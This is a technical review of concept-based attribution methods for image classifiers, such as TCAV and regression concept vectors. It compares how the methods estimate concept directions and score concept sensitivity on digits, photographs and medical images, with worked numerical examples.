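# Concept-based attribution methods for image classifiers beyond medical imaging

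## What concept attribution is and how medical imaging shaped it

Concept attribution is a family of methods for finding out which concepts an image classifier responds to. A concept is a property that a person can name or measure, such as stripes, the colour red, the average size of the cell nuclei, or a surgeon's ink mark on the skin. An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each label on a fixed list, such as "zebra" and "fire engine", or "tumour" and "no tumour". Concept attribution traces those scores to concepts, while many other explanation methods trace them to single pixels.

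Researchers at Google introduced the best-known concept-based method in 2017. Medical-imaging groups then adapted it and tested their versions on handwritten digits, clothing pictures and ordinary photographs. Concept-based methods are now established in medical work. *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (Salahuddin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2021) lists them as one of nine types of explanation method, and *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) lists them as one of five types for the computer analysis of tissue slides.

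### From pixels to class scores

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. Most classifiers in this literature are convolutional neural networks, which pass the grid through many layers. A typical layer slides many small filters over the previous layer's output, and each filter produces a map, called a channel, of where its pattern occurs. Early layers respond to edges and colours, and later ones to textures, parts of objects and whole objects. The last layer gives one raw score per class, and a final step turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

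A layer's activations are the numbers it produces for an image. Averaging each channel over the whole image leaves one number per channel, or 2,048 numbers in a late layer of Inception V3, a photograph classifier used in many of the experiments. Concept attribution uses these numbers as coordinates, so each image becomes a point in a space with 2,048 axes, and images with similar activations lie close together.

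It also needs gradients. For each number in an earlier part of the network, a gradient gives how fast a chosen output would rise or fall if that number grew slightly while the others stayed fixed. Training a network already uses gradients, so the code for computing them exists, and one backward pass through the layers is enough.

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman explained single classifications by taking the gradient of a class score with respect to every pixel. They drew the result as a saliency map, an image that is brightest where a small change to the pixel would change the score most. Raw saliency maps tend to be noisy, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). Grad-CAM, a common alternative, starts from a late layer instead of the pixels. It weights each channel in that layer by its average gradient for the class,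 adds the weighted channels together and keeps the positive part, which gives a coarse heatmap.

### What a saliency map can and cannot show

A saliency map shows where in an image a classifier's evidence lies. This makes it good at exposing reliance on, for example, a text marker in the corner of an X-ray. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) credit such maps with early evidence that chest X-ray models relied on hospital markers. These markers are shortcuts, cues that predict the label in the data without being a sound reason for it. But some properties, such as the overall brightness of an image, to take their example, don't belong to any particular set of pixels. Even when a map picks out one object, it doesn't show which characteristic of the object matters. If it highlights a zebra's flank, the classifier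 could be responding to the stripes, the black-and-white contrast or the curve of the belly.

This gap is a particular problem in medicine. Pathologists grade breast cancer partly by the size, shape and texture of the nuclei, and a heatmap that highlights the nuclei cannot show which of the three the classifier used. Patrício, Neves and Teixeira (2022) observe in *Explainable Deep Learning Methods in Medical Image Classification* that anatomical structures and artefacts are often harder to identify than the contents of general images, so guessing by eye is also less practical. According to Innani and colleagues, gradient heatmaps in pathology are also sensitive to the scanner, the stain and the hospital.

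Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, tested how much people learn from saliency maps. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption along the bottom, and used the networks' accuracy on caption-free pictures to estimate whether the object or the caption had mattered more. Fifty online workers then judged the same thing from the maps. They were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. The experiment covered only three classes and two kinds of map, but the result is still a problem for saliency maps, because the caption and the object sit in different parts of the picture and a map should show which part mattered more.

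Saliency maps can still be useful where a concept method fails. Janizek and colleagues tested their own concept method on eight pairs of simple visual properties. It failed on two pairs, left versus right and top versus bottom, and they still recommend saliency maps for these. Some recent work combines the two approaches. For example, *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) draws a separate map for each concept.

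### A concept as a direction

Kim and colleagues proposed an alternative that starts from examples. To study stripes, an analyst collects photographs of striped things and a second set of random photographs, runs both through the trained network, and compares where the two groups fall in a layer's activation space. If the layer carries usable information about stripes, the striped photographs lie towards one side. The direction towards that side is a concept vector. A concept vector derived from examples with and without the concept, as here, is called a concept activation vector, or CAV.

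The probe set is the set of images used to learn or test concept vectors. These images need not come from the network's training data. For the class "dumbbell", Kim and colleagues used only 30 pictures per concept from an image search. Learning and testing the vectors does not change the network.

Once there is a direction, every method in this literature tests whether the output changes if the image has more of this property. The gradient determines how fast the zebra score changes as the activations move in any direction. The rate of change in the stripe direction is the conceptual sensitivity. If it is positive, more stripes mean a higher zebra score.

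To compute the sensitivity, the analyst shifts the network's activations rather than editing the photograph to make it stripier. This assumes that a straight direction in activation space captures the concept, and that the network would respond to a stripier photograph as it does to the shifted activations. Either assumption can fail, and much of the later work studies when each one does.

### How the methods developed

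Kim and colleagues' 2018 paper on their method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), already covered both photographs and medical images. They confirmed that two widely used photograph classifiers rely on stripes for zebras and red for fire engines, and found that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron". They also tested a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, a sight-threatening eye disease, from pictures of the retina. At the most severe grade, the signs that doctors use scored high. At the mild grade, a sign of moderate disease also scored high, which matched the model's frequent error of grading mild cases as moderate.

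TCAV needs examples with and without a concept, so it doesn't suit a quantity like nucleus area. Every nucleus has an area, and a pathologist wants to know how large it is. Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018), of HES-SO (the University of Applied Sciences Western Switzerland) and the University of Geneva, therefore learned the concept's direction from measurements in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*. Their regression concept vector, or RCV, points towards larger values of a quantity such as average nucleus area. They first tried it on a tumour classifier for lymph-node tissue. In *UBS*, Yeche, Harrison and Berthier (2019) applied concept vectors to radiomics, which describes medical scans by hand-designed measurements.

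The Swiss group was the first to apply this measured kind of concept outside medicine. In *Concept attribution*, Graziani, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2020) extended RCVs to problems with more than two classes and tested them on handwritten digits, breast tissue and retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease of premature infants. The digits served as a controlled check because their concepts were simple enough that the right answer was obvious beforehand.

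Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), a group around the dermatology department and the Keiser laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, were more concerned about wrong answers. Their paper, *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, introduced Robust Concept Activation Vectors (RCAV). RCAV moves the activations a fixed distance along the concept vector and recomputes the output, whereas TCAV uses only the gradient. They tested RCAV on clothing pictures with artificial textures, on lymph-node slides with altered contrast, and on photographs, where they counted false alarms.

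All of these methods require someone to choose the concepts. In *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition*, Graziani, O'Mahony and colleagues (2023) argue that this introduces bias, because people ask about what they already expect, and that in biology or chemistry the relevant concepts may be hard to define at all. The team, from HES-SO Valais, the University of Limerick and the company Biognosys, instead extracted candidate directions from the model's activations using singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard matrix technique. Despite the group's medical background, the main experiments used photographs and the Inception V3 classifier.

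In February 2026, Janizek and colleagues, a Stanford group working in radiology, dermatology and computer science, applied concept vectors to large multimodal models, a newer kind of model that takes text and images together and answers in words. In their method, visual concept ranking (VCR), a second model scores each probe image against tens of thousands of words, so nobody has to label examples by hand. They checked VCR on synthetic shapes before applying it to photographs of skin lesions, with supplementary tests on chest X-rays and Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. On the skin images, VCR identified "tattoo" as an important concept, which turned out to represent the blue and purple ink that dermatologists use to mark lesions for biopsy.

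### The images

A few public datasets recur throughout this work. "Natural images" here means ordinary photographs of objects, animals, people and scenes. Pictures of digits and clothing are also non-medical, but a method that works on them has not been tested on the clutter of a real photograph.

| Dataset | What it holds | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits | Non-medical |
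| Fashion-MNIST | 70,000 images in the same format, showing ten types of clothing, shoes and bags | Non-medical |
| ImageNet | More than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, in the version most studies use | Natural |
| Caltech-101 | About 9,000 photographs of objects in 101 categories | Natural |
| CelebA | About 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, with 40 yes-or-no attributes such as "smiling" | Natural |
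| CUB | About 11,800 photographs of 200 bird species, with attributes such as bill shape | Natural |
| CAMELYON | Scanned microscope slides of lymph nodes from breast cancer patients, some with the tumour outlined; CAMELYON16 and CAMELYON17 are its two releases | Medical |

### Three meanings of "generalises"

In the 2020 paper, Graziani and colleagues cite the digit and medical experiments together as evidence of "versatility", and Janizek and colleagues cite Imagenette as a sign of "broad applicability". Such claims can mean three different things.

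The weakest claim is that the procedure runs on other images. It nearly always does, because it needs only a probe set and a network whose activations and gradients can be inspected. But the concept may not apply to the new images. Area makes sense for a digit as well as for a nucleus, but Graziani and colleagues note that colour measures are undefined for single-channel images such as CT scans.

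A stronger claim is that the answers are as accurate on the new images as on the old. Testing this requires cases where the true answer is known, which Pfau and colleagues created by altering images and recording how much each prediction changed. They then measured how often RCAV ranked a pair of images correctly by sensitivity. Using the same code, it did so for 92% of pairs on the contrast-altered lymph-node slides and 64% on the textured clothing, where chance is 50%. The gap can't be attributed purely to the difference between medical and non-medical images, because the concepts also differed, and a uniform shift in contrast may be easier to capture than a zigzag pattern. Accuracy is not assured on medical images either. *ICON decomposition* (2026) reports a test on ten skin-cancer classifiers that relied to very different degrees on an inserted microscope-lens artefact, and CAV-based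 scores for the artefact stayed high for all ten.

The third meaning is that a concept vector learned on one set of images still works on another. This can only hold within one network, since the vector's coordinates belong to a particular layer and have no meaning in a different model. The original RCV study already relied on a modest version of this. Graziani and colleagues learned their vectors from 300 breast-tissue patches in a separate dataset with outlined nuclei, then used them to explain predictions on CAMELYON patches. The two sets were similar, since both show stained tissue under a microscope.

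Janizek and colleagues tested whether a probe set can mislead when its statistics differ from those of the training data. They trained 60 models on images in which a property was negatively correlated with a label, then learned the concept vectors from images in which the correlation was positive. VCR still gave the right direction of effect in 92% of cases, compared with 18% for a method that uses only correlations between concepts and outputs. However, both sets consisted of simple drawn shapes and differed only in the correlation.

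## Choosing concepts and finding their directions in the network

To test a concept, an analyst first has to specify it in a form that a program can compare with activations. The analyst can specify it with example images, measurements or words, and which takes the least effort depends on the kind of image.

Example images work well for properties that are either present or absent, such as stripes. Example photographs are easy to find. An image search is enough for many concepts, and Broden, a collection of four photograph datasets, has labels for more than 1,190 objects, parts, colours, scenes and textures. Medical examples are expensive because someone with clinical training usually has to label them.

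Measurements suit medical images better than ordinary photographs, since doctors already use them. In the 2020 paper, Graziani and colleagues advise starting from written guidelines and from questions a physician might ask, such as whether the shape of the nuclei matters to the tumour label. The Nottingham system for grading breast cancer, for instance, considers how well the tissue forms tubes, how irregular the nuclei are and how many cells are dividing. A program can measure each of these. Nucleus area is the number of pixels inside the nuclei's outlines, and about 30 images can be enough to learn the concept's direction. Most of the labour is in producing the outlines, which a person or a segmentation program has to draw. Photographs rarely come with criteria like these. There is no standard stripe density for identifying a zebra, for example, although general measures of texture and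 contrast work on most images.

Defining concepts with words takes the least work. A vision-language model such as CLIP trains on images paired with text and learns to give an image and a matching phrase similar coordinates, so it can score how well any word fits any image. Visual concept ranking, a method by Janizek and colleagues, fits a linear model to these scores. The scores are only as good as the vision-language model, and medical images usually need a specialised one.

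### Concepts from text alone

*TextCAVs* (Nicolson, Gal and Noble, 2024) goes further and uses no concept images. The method runs a set of images without concept labels through both CLIP and the classifier under study, then trains one linear map from CLIP's activation space to the classifier's and another back. Training penalises errors in each map's output. It also penalises any point that does not return to where it started after passing through both maps, and this second penalty applies to text as well as images.

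To get a concept vector, the analyst then gives CLIP a word or sentence and translates the result into the classifier's space. Nicolson and colleagues use the layer just before the class scores, where each score is a weighted sum of the activations. The gradient there is the same for every image, so the analyst needs only a concept's text to test it.

They tried this on ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer photograph classifier trained on ImageNet, using a list of concepts from a language model. The highest-ranked concepts included gannet, seagull and shearwater for "albatross", and mp3 player and cordless phone for "cellphone". These concepts are sensibly related to the classes, so the vectors carry the words' meanings. But a seagull is not a part or property of an albatross, so the list doesn't show which features of the picture the classifier uses.

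In a more demanding medical test, Nicolson and colleagues trained a chest X-ray classifier on data from which they had removed every patient who had atelectasis (a collapsed lung) but no support device, such as a tube or pacemaker. This made devices a shortcut for the diagnosis. They used 5,000 sentences from radiology reports as concepts and replaced CLIP with BiomedCLIP, a medical counterpart. Of the 50 sentences that ranked highest for atelectasis, 44 concerned devices, compared with 13 for a classifier trained on the full data. The method clearly picked up the planted shortcut. The 13 are harder to interpret, because Nicolson and colleagues could not tell whether such noise came from unexpected features that the classifier really uses, an imperfect translation or noisy gradients.

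### Fitting the direction

With example images, the traditional method is to train a linear classifier, usually a support vector machine or logistic regression, to separate the activations of images with the concept from those without it. The CAV is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary. A simpler method subtracts the average activation of one group from that of the other. Elisha and colleagues use this difference of means in *ConEx*.

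When a concept is measured rather than labeled, least-squares regression finds the vector *v* and constant *b* that bring *v·a + b* closest to the measured values, where *a* is an image's activations. The RCV is *v* scaled to length one. Ridge regression adds a penalty of λ times the squared length of *v*, which discourages large weights and so limits overfitting when there are more channels than images.

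These methods can disagree even on tidy data. Suppose four images have activations (1,0), (2,0), (3,1) and (4,1), and their concept measurements are 10, 20, 30 and 40. The measurement is exactly ten times the first channel, so regression gives the direction (1,0) and ignores the second channel. Now split the images at 25 and compare the halves. The low half averages (1.5, 0) and the high half (3.5, 1), so the difference of means is (2,1), about 27 degrees away. The second channel enters because it is correlated with the concept. Other standard methods give other answers:

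| Method | Data used | Direction | Angle from (1,0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | Measurements | (1,0) | 0° |
| Ridge regression, λ = 1 | Measurements | (3,1) | 18° |
| Covariance of each channel with the measurement | Measurements | (5,2) | 22° |
| Difference of means | Split at 25 | (2,1) | 27° |
| Classifier with the widest margin | Split at 25 | (1,1) | 45° |

The choice of direction can reverse a conclusion. If a class score rises by 1 per unit of the first channel and falls by 3 per unit of the second, moving along (1,0) raises it and moving along (2,1) lowers it. If the second channel responds to the concept itself, (2,1) is the better direction, because activations shift roughly that way as the concept increases, but if the channel responds to something that only accompanies the concept in these four images, (1,0) is better.

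Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, argue against using classifiers or regressions to find a concept's direction. Both look for the weights that best predict the concept, and good predictors also use channels unrelated to it. For example, if one channel responds to stripes plus lighting and another to lighting alone, the best predictor of stripes is the first channel minus the second, although adding stripes to a photograph would change only the first. Pahde and colleagues instead estimate how each channel varies with the concept by dividing the channel's covariance with the concept label by the label's variance. They call the result a pattern CAV.

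They tested this on images where they could add or remove the concept: a timestamp on skin photographs, extra brightness on hand X-rays, and body parts of synthetic birds. In all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16 network, pattern CAVs were closer than support-vector CAVs to the change in activations that the concept caused. Support-vector CAVs were better at separating images with the concept from images without it, which is what they are trained to do. The pattern is arguably the right target for conceptual sensitivity, since sensitivity is about what happens when an image gains the concept. However, an inserted timestamp doesn't bring other content with it, as concepts in natural photographs often do. Horses tend to appear with grass, for example, so a difference of means will include the grass.

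### When the estimators coincide

Some methods in recent papers differ only in name. Pahde and colleagues show that, with yes-or-no labels, the pattern CAV is the difference of means. *E-TCAV* (2026) uses the same formula under the name SignalCAV.

*Concept Activation Vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) added two more methods to this family. FastCAV, a recent and fast method, draws a vector from the average of all the images to the average of the concept images. The overall average lies on the line between the average of the concept images and the average of the other images, so FastCAV points the same way as the difference of means, and is half as long when the two groups are equal in size. The length doesn't affect whether a sensitivity is positive or negative, so the two methods give identical TCAV scores.

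When the groups are equal in size and the penalty is large enough, ridge regression finds nearly the same direction as the other two methods, because the penalty outweighs the correlations between channels and the solution approaches a scaled-down difference of means. With a small penalty, the direction can differ. In Schnoor and colleagues' experiments on synthetic data, ridge regression's classification error matched that of the other two methods once the penalty was large.

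The ridge penalty therefore changes the RCV's direction as well as suppressing noise. In the four-image example, raising λ turns the RCV from (1,0) towards (5,2), so tuning λ for the best fit also means choosing between two ideas of what the direction should be.

### Pooling, and how well measurements fit

The original RCV study by Graziani and colleagues flattened a layer's channel maps into a single list, which gives every position in every channel its own weight. The list can contain millions of numbers, and moving a large nucleus from the top left of the image to the bottom right produces a list with almost nothing in common with the first. Their 2020 paper instead used spatial pooling, which reduces each channel to the average or maximum of its map. Pooling discards position, which doesn't matter for nucleus area but makes it unsuitable for a concept such as "on the left".

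They judged each RCV by R², the share of a measurement's variation that the regression accounts for. A perfect fit scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0.

| Images | Concepts | Features | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, zeros and ones | Area, perimeter, eccentricity | Small network without convolutions | 0.91–0.95 |
| MNIST, all ten digits | The same | The same, with one more layer | 0.86–0.95 |
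| Breast tissue | Nucleus area and three nucleus textures | Two deep layers, unpooled | 0.42–0.50 |
| Breast tissue | The same | The same layers, average pooling | 0.32–0.62 |
| Breast tissue | The same | The same layers, maximum pooling | 0.52–0.70 |
| Retinal vessel maps | Six measures of vessel width, curvature and twisting | Five layers, average pooling | 0.54–0.80 |

Maximum pooling improved R² in the deep layers of the tissue classifier. In the last of them, R² rose from 0.46 to 0.60 for nucleus area and from 0.50 to 0.70 for angular second moment, a measure of texture uniformity. In early layers, pooling could sharply reduce R². In one, the value for nucleus area fell from 0.32 to zero, perhaps because early channels respond to edges and colours, and a patch's strongest edge is a poor predictor of nucleus size.

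Ridge regression helped less. On pooled tissue features, it reached 0.71 for angular second moment in the last layer, compared with 0.70 without a penalty. In the retina experiment, it raised the fit for average vessel diameter from 0.73 to 0.81 with average pooling, but another table in the same paper reports 0.80 without a penalty, so the size of that gain is uncertain.

The number of channels is another reason for caution. Graziani and colleagues also computed an adjusted R², which corrects for the number of inputs to the regression. In the tissue classifier's first layer, with 64 pooled channels and 300 patches, this correction lowered R² from 0.34 to 0.16 for nucleus area and from 0.24 to 0.04 for contrast. The later layers had too many channels for the correction to be valid.

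The digit results look much better because the task is easier. A digit is a single object on a blank background, and a program can measure it without error. Its area is close to the sum of its pixel values, so a linear model could estimate it directly from the input. The tissue measurements are averages over many nuclei in a crowded patch, and they depend on how someone outlined those nuclei.

Using only zeros and ones makes the task even easier. Ones are long and thin, and zeros are round with a long outline, so any direction that separates the two digits will predict all three measures fairly well, and the network was trained to find such a direction. The RCVs for eccentricity (how far a shape departs from a circle) and perimeter were 174 degrees apart, almost exactly opposite, so in this network the two concepts were practically one. To avoid this kind of mixing, *Reproducibility study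 on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends taking the images with and without a concept from the same class. The fits stayed high across all ten digits, so class separation doesn't fully explain them. The cleanness of the images probably accounts for much of the rest.

Eccentricity gives the most direct comparison because Graziani and colleagues measured it in both digits and breast tissue. For images of the digits zero and one, the regression had an R² of 0.91. For breast tissue, the R² for the average eccentricity of the nuclei was low and unstable, and they dropped this measure from the analysis.

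The retina results come from black-and-white maps of the blood vessels, which a separate network had extracted from the photographs. These maps look more like images of digits than like ordinary retinal photographs. The regression also used only normal eyes and the most severe class. Leaving out the intermediate cases widens the spread of the measurements and tends to raise R². None of the experiments in the 2020 paper used natural images, so its R² values can't show how well a measured concept would fit on a cluttered photograph.

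### The probe set changes the vector

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested how changing the probe set affects the concept vectors learned for the same classifier. For a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, they learned vectors for 32 concepts from each of two photograph datasets, ADE20k and Pascal. They then compared the two vectors for each concept by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The similarity averaged about 0.08 across concepts and was slightly negative for "rock".

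The concepts were not especially difficult to learn. Given one image with the concept and one without, the vectors ranked the right one higher about 92% of the time in ADE20k and 88% in Pascal. Yet the two vectors for the same concept had almost no similarity. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that this is because the datasets contain different things. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images. Some of the difference may also be estimation noise, since many directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions can separate the same two groups.

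They advise choosing a probe set that resembles the classifier's training data. This is easier in pathology than for photographs. A second set of stained breast tissue images will look much like the first, but few large photograph datasets have concept labels, and each has its own mix of scenes. The images without the concept also matter. Schnoor and colleagues point out that analysts choose them rather arbitrarily, and show that tampering with the concept vector can push TCAV scores towards 0 or 1.

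### Concepts that are harder than the class

Explaining "bedroom" by "bed" makes sense if the network detects beds and uses them to recognise bedrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether such concepts are easier to detect than the classes they are supposed to explain. They trained linear models to detect concepts from the features of a network trained on photographs, and scored them by average precision, adjusted to make rare and common concepts comparable. The median score was 7.6% for Broden concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. The gap was wider on the bird dataset CUB, at 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, higher than all five concepts that one method used to explain it, including "toilet" (39.9%) and "shower" (18.8%).

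The comparison slightly favors the classes, because their scores came from a network trained on them, while the concept scores relied on features that another network had learned for ImageNet. However, Ramaswamy and colleagues also tried features from a scene network and found no significant difference. A low score doesn't prove that the network ignores a concept, because the network might encode it in a way that no single direction captures. A concept vector would be unreliable in both cases, so Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class.

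They also recommend keeping the list of concepts short. In their study with 125 online workers, people spotted 72% of the concepts present in a photograph when they had 8 to look for, and 57% when they had 32.

### Accurate vectors that point at something else

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) show in *Probing the Probes* that high accuracy, the usual evidence that a CAV has captured its concept, is weak evidence. They used ResNet-50 and 148 object concepts from Broden, such as "horse" and "car". For each concept, they trained a classifier on 50 images with the object and 50 without. They then collected 50 images that the classifier wrongly classified as containing the object, and trained a second classifier with these images in place of the real examples, so the second "horse" classifier was trained without any images of horses.

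On new images, the ordinary classifiers were right 81% of the time and the ones trained on mistakes 74%, where guessing would give 50%. The average cosine similarity between the two vectors was 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", two objects that often share a room. Much of what the ordinary vectors had picked up was evidently the things that usually appear with an object. Some of the overlap may instead come from real resemblance, since a picture mistaken for a horse could show a cow, which looks like a horse.

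A second test replaced the background of each test image with a random one. In the main comparison, accuracy fell from 83% to 55% for ordinary classifiers and from 80% to 54% for the difference of means. The odd look of pasted backgrounds may have caused some of the drop, but accuracy should have fallen less for a vector that tracked the object.

This complicates the case for the difference of means. Its accuracy did not improve as Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues added training images, because a few counterexamples, such as a horse on a beach, barely change an average. They recommend it when examples are scarce and a classifier when examples are plentiful. Pahde and colleagues' results support using it for artefacts like timestamps, which can appear on any image. Neither method is safe for objects in photographs, because the objects are correlated with their surroundings.

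Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested several remedies:

- **Pooling.** It raised the ordinary classifiers' accuracy slightly, to 85% on normal images and 57% on images with new backgrounds.
- **Outlines of the object.** A vector trained to respond only where the object is was right 73% of the time on normal images and 61% on new backgrounds, with pooling in both cases. It tended to pick up surface texture, such as the shiny metal of cars.
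- **A blend.** The average of a classifier vector and an outline vector, again with pooling, reached 85% and 59%.
- **Localisation maps.** These show which parts of an image the vector responds to. For "building", the maps often lit up the upper corners of the picture, possibly as a sign of open sky.

The outline method should suit pathology, where measuring nuclei already requires outlines, but the experiments covered only everyday objects. None of the remedies got far above 60% on new backgrounds. The vectors were still of some use, since moving activations along the "dog" vector raised the scores of dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with close to 50% for most other classes.

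The same doubt applies to R². A regression can predict nucleus area from anything correlated with it, so a good fit on held-out patches from the same source does not show that the regression relies on nucleus area itself.

### Generated images as examples

Image generators can easily produce examples of any concept that someone can describe. In *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) tested whether such images can replace real ones. They had three generators (Flux 1.1, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and GPT-Image-1) make 200 images of each of 41 concepts, including textures, materials and objects. They then computed difference-of-means vectors from these images in four ImageNet classifiers and compared them with vectors from real photographs.

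The average cosine similarity was between 0.54 and 0.59, depending on the generator. Difference-of-means vectors tend to resemble one another even when they represent different concepts, which makes this result less impressive. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.36 between pooled vectors for different concepts, though they used another network and another set of concepts.

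Results also varied widely between concepts. For "cloister", Stable Diffusion's images gave a similarity of 0.89 and GPT-Image-1's only 0.39. For "fin", no generator got above 0.32. Two batches of generated images matched each other more closely than two batches of real ones, which suggests that the generators kept producing the same few versions of a concept.

The differences affected the explanations. According to the paper's supplement, the average importance of stripes for the class "zebra", which measures the size of the concept's contribution, was 0.195 with real examples and 0.111, 0.089 or 0.033 with generated ones, depending on the generator. TCAV scores, which reflect only the direction of the effect, varied less. They were 0.93 with real stripes and 0.99, 0.90 and 0.62 with generated ones.

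Astolfi and colleagues also used an image editor to remove concepts from the test photographs, for example the grass around a golf ball. Importance scores fell by 0.031 on average for vectors built from real examples, and by about half as much for vectors built from generated ones. All 41 concepts were everyday ones, and each generator worked from fixed prompts without real examples to imitate. Astolfi and colleagues leave specialised concepts, for which real examples cost the most, to future work.

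## Scoring how strongly a prediction depends on a concept

A concept vector shows that a network's activations carry information about a concept, but not that the network uses that information to make predictions. For example, a dog breed classifier may encode whether a photograph was taken outdoors even if this doesn't affect which breed it predicts. To test whether a prediction depends on the concept, an analyst measures how the output for a class changes when the activations move along the vector.

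Conceptual sensitivity is the slope of this response for one image. Let *a* be the image's activations at the chosen layer, *v* the concept vector scaled to length one, and *h(a)* the class output that the later layers compute from *a*. The sensitivity is the directional derivative of *h* along *v*:

S = limit of [h(a + εv) − h(a)] / ε as ε shrinks to zero = v · ∇h(a)

Programs use the second form, which multiplies each number in the gradient by the matching number in the concept vector and adds up the results. In the earlier four-image example, the class score rose by 1 per unit of the first channel and fell by 3 per unit of the second, so the gradient was (1, −3). The direction (1, 0) gives a sensitivity of 1, while (2, 1), scaled to length one, gives −0.45.

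The class output can be a probability or the raw score from which the probability is computed. In the 2020 paper, Graziani and colleagues use the probability for networks with two classes and the raw score for networks with more. With two classes, the slope of a probability *p* contains the factor *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5 and about 0.01 when *p* is 0.99. Images with probabilities close to 0 or 1 therefore have small sensitivities to every concept.

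### From single images to a whole class

The TCAV score is the share of a class's images whose sensitivity is positive:

TCAV = (number of images in the class with S > 0) / (number of images in the class)

A score near 1 means that more of the concept almost always raises the class output, and a score near 0 means that it almost never does. A score near 0.5 means that the sensitivities are positive about as often as they are negative. The score ignores the size of each sensitivity, so 0.01 counts as much as 5.

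Graziani and colleagues proposed the bidirectional relevance (Br) score in 2018 because they wanted to take size into account. It multiplies the fit of the concept regression by the mean sensitivity and divides by the standard deviation of the sensitivities:

Br = R² × (mean of S / standard deviation of S)

The sign of Br gives the average direction of the effect. Dividing by the standard deviation favours concepts whose effects are consistent across similar images, and R² moves the score towards zero when the vector barely predicts the concept. After computing Br for every concept, the analyst divides all the scores by the largest absolute value so that they lie between −1 and 1.

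The two scores can disagree even about the direction of an effect. Suppose an analyst measures two concepts on the same five images:

| | Concept A | Concept B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivities | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, −0.50 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Mean | −0.092 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation | 0.228 | 0.071 |
| R² | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| TCAV | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Br before scaling | −0.24 | 4.24 |
| Br after scaling | −0.06 | 1 |

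For concept A, TCAV indicates a mostly positive influence and Br a weak negative one. Both correctly describe the five numbers, because more of concept A slightly raises the output for four images and sharply lowers it for the fifth. TCAV is the better guide if the fifth image is a scanning error, but it hides the most important result if that image represents a rare type of tumour.

Br measures how consistent an effect is rather than how large it is. If every sensitivity for concept B were a thousand times smaller, the mean and the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor and Br would still be 4.24. The scaling step removes more information about size, because the top concept always receives 1 or −1, even if none of the concepts on the list matters much. On held-out images, R² can fall below zero, which would reverse the sign of Br, so a concept with a negative R² should be dropped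 before scoring.

### Scores for digits and tissue

Graziani and colleagues computed both scores for a network that separates handwritten zeros from ones, and for their tumour classifier. The digit network outputs the probability of a one, and the tumour classifier outputs the probability of a tumour.

| Images | Concept | TCAV | Br |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, zeros and ones | Area | 0 | −1.0 |
| MNIST, zeros and ones | Eccentricity | 1.0 | 0.92 |
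| MNIST, zeros and ones | Perimeter | 0 | −0.92 |
| Breast tissue | Nucleus area | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Breast tissue | Contrast | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Breast tissue | Angular second moment | 0.05 | −0.53 |
| Breast tissue | Correlation | 0.01 | −1 |

As expected, a longer, thinner shape pushes the digit prediction towards one, and a larger area or perimeter pushes it towards zero. TCAV and Br agree on all three concepts. Graziani and colleagues write that TCAV identifies only eccentricity as relevant, but this misreads the score. A TCAV score of 0 for area means that no image had a positive sensitivity, and the negative Br confirms that the influence was consistently negative. For an irrelevant concept, the signs should be mixed or change when the vector is relearned, and the score should average about 0.5.

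The design of the digit network also limits what this test can show. It has one hidden layer feeding a single output. If *w* holds the weights from that layer to the output, an image's sensitivity there is *p*(1 − *p*) times *w · v*. Because *p*(1 − *p*) is always positive and *w · v* is the same for every image, a concept's sensitivities all have the same sign, and TCAV can only be 0 or 1. The ratio of mean to standard deviation also has the same absolute value for every concept, because *w · v* cancels, so scaled Br scores should differ only in sign and R². R² was 0.95 for area and 0.91 for the other two concepts, which would give those two a scaled score of 0.96, close to the reported 0.92. The digit test confirms that Br gets the directions right, but it provides almost no evidence about whether Br can rank concepts by importance.

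The tissue scores are more informative because the tumour network has many non-linear layers. Correlation, which here measures how predictable neighbouring pixels are within a nucleus, strongly shifts the prediction away from the tumour label, while contrast shifts it towards that label. Graziani and colleagues link the contrast result to unusually dark nuclei, which pathologists treat as a sign of abnormality.

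The disagreement in the worked example also occurs in real data, for nucleus area. Only 34% of its sensitivities were positive, yet Br was positive, so the mean sensitivity must have been above zero. Larger nuclei may have slightly lowered the tumour probability for most patches and raised it considerably for a minority, or the published figures may average over several refitted vectors. A histogram of the sensitivities would show which explanation is correct, and is worth drawing whenever the two scores conflict.

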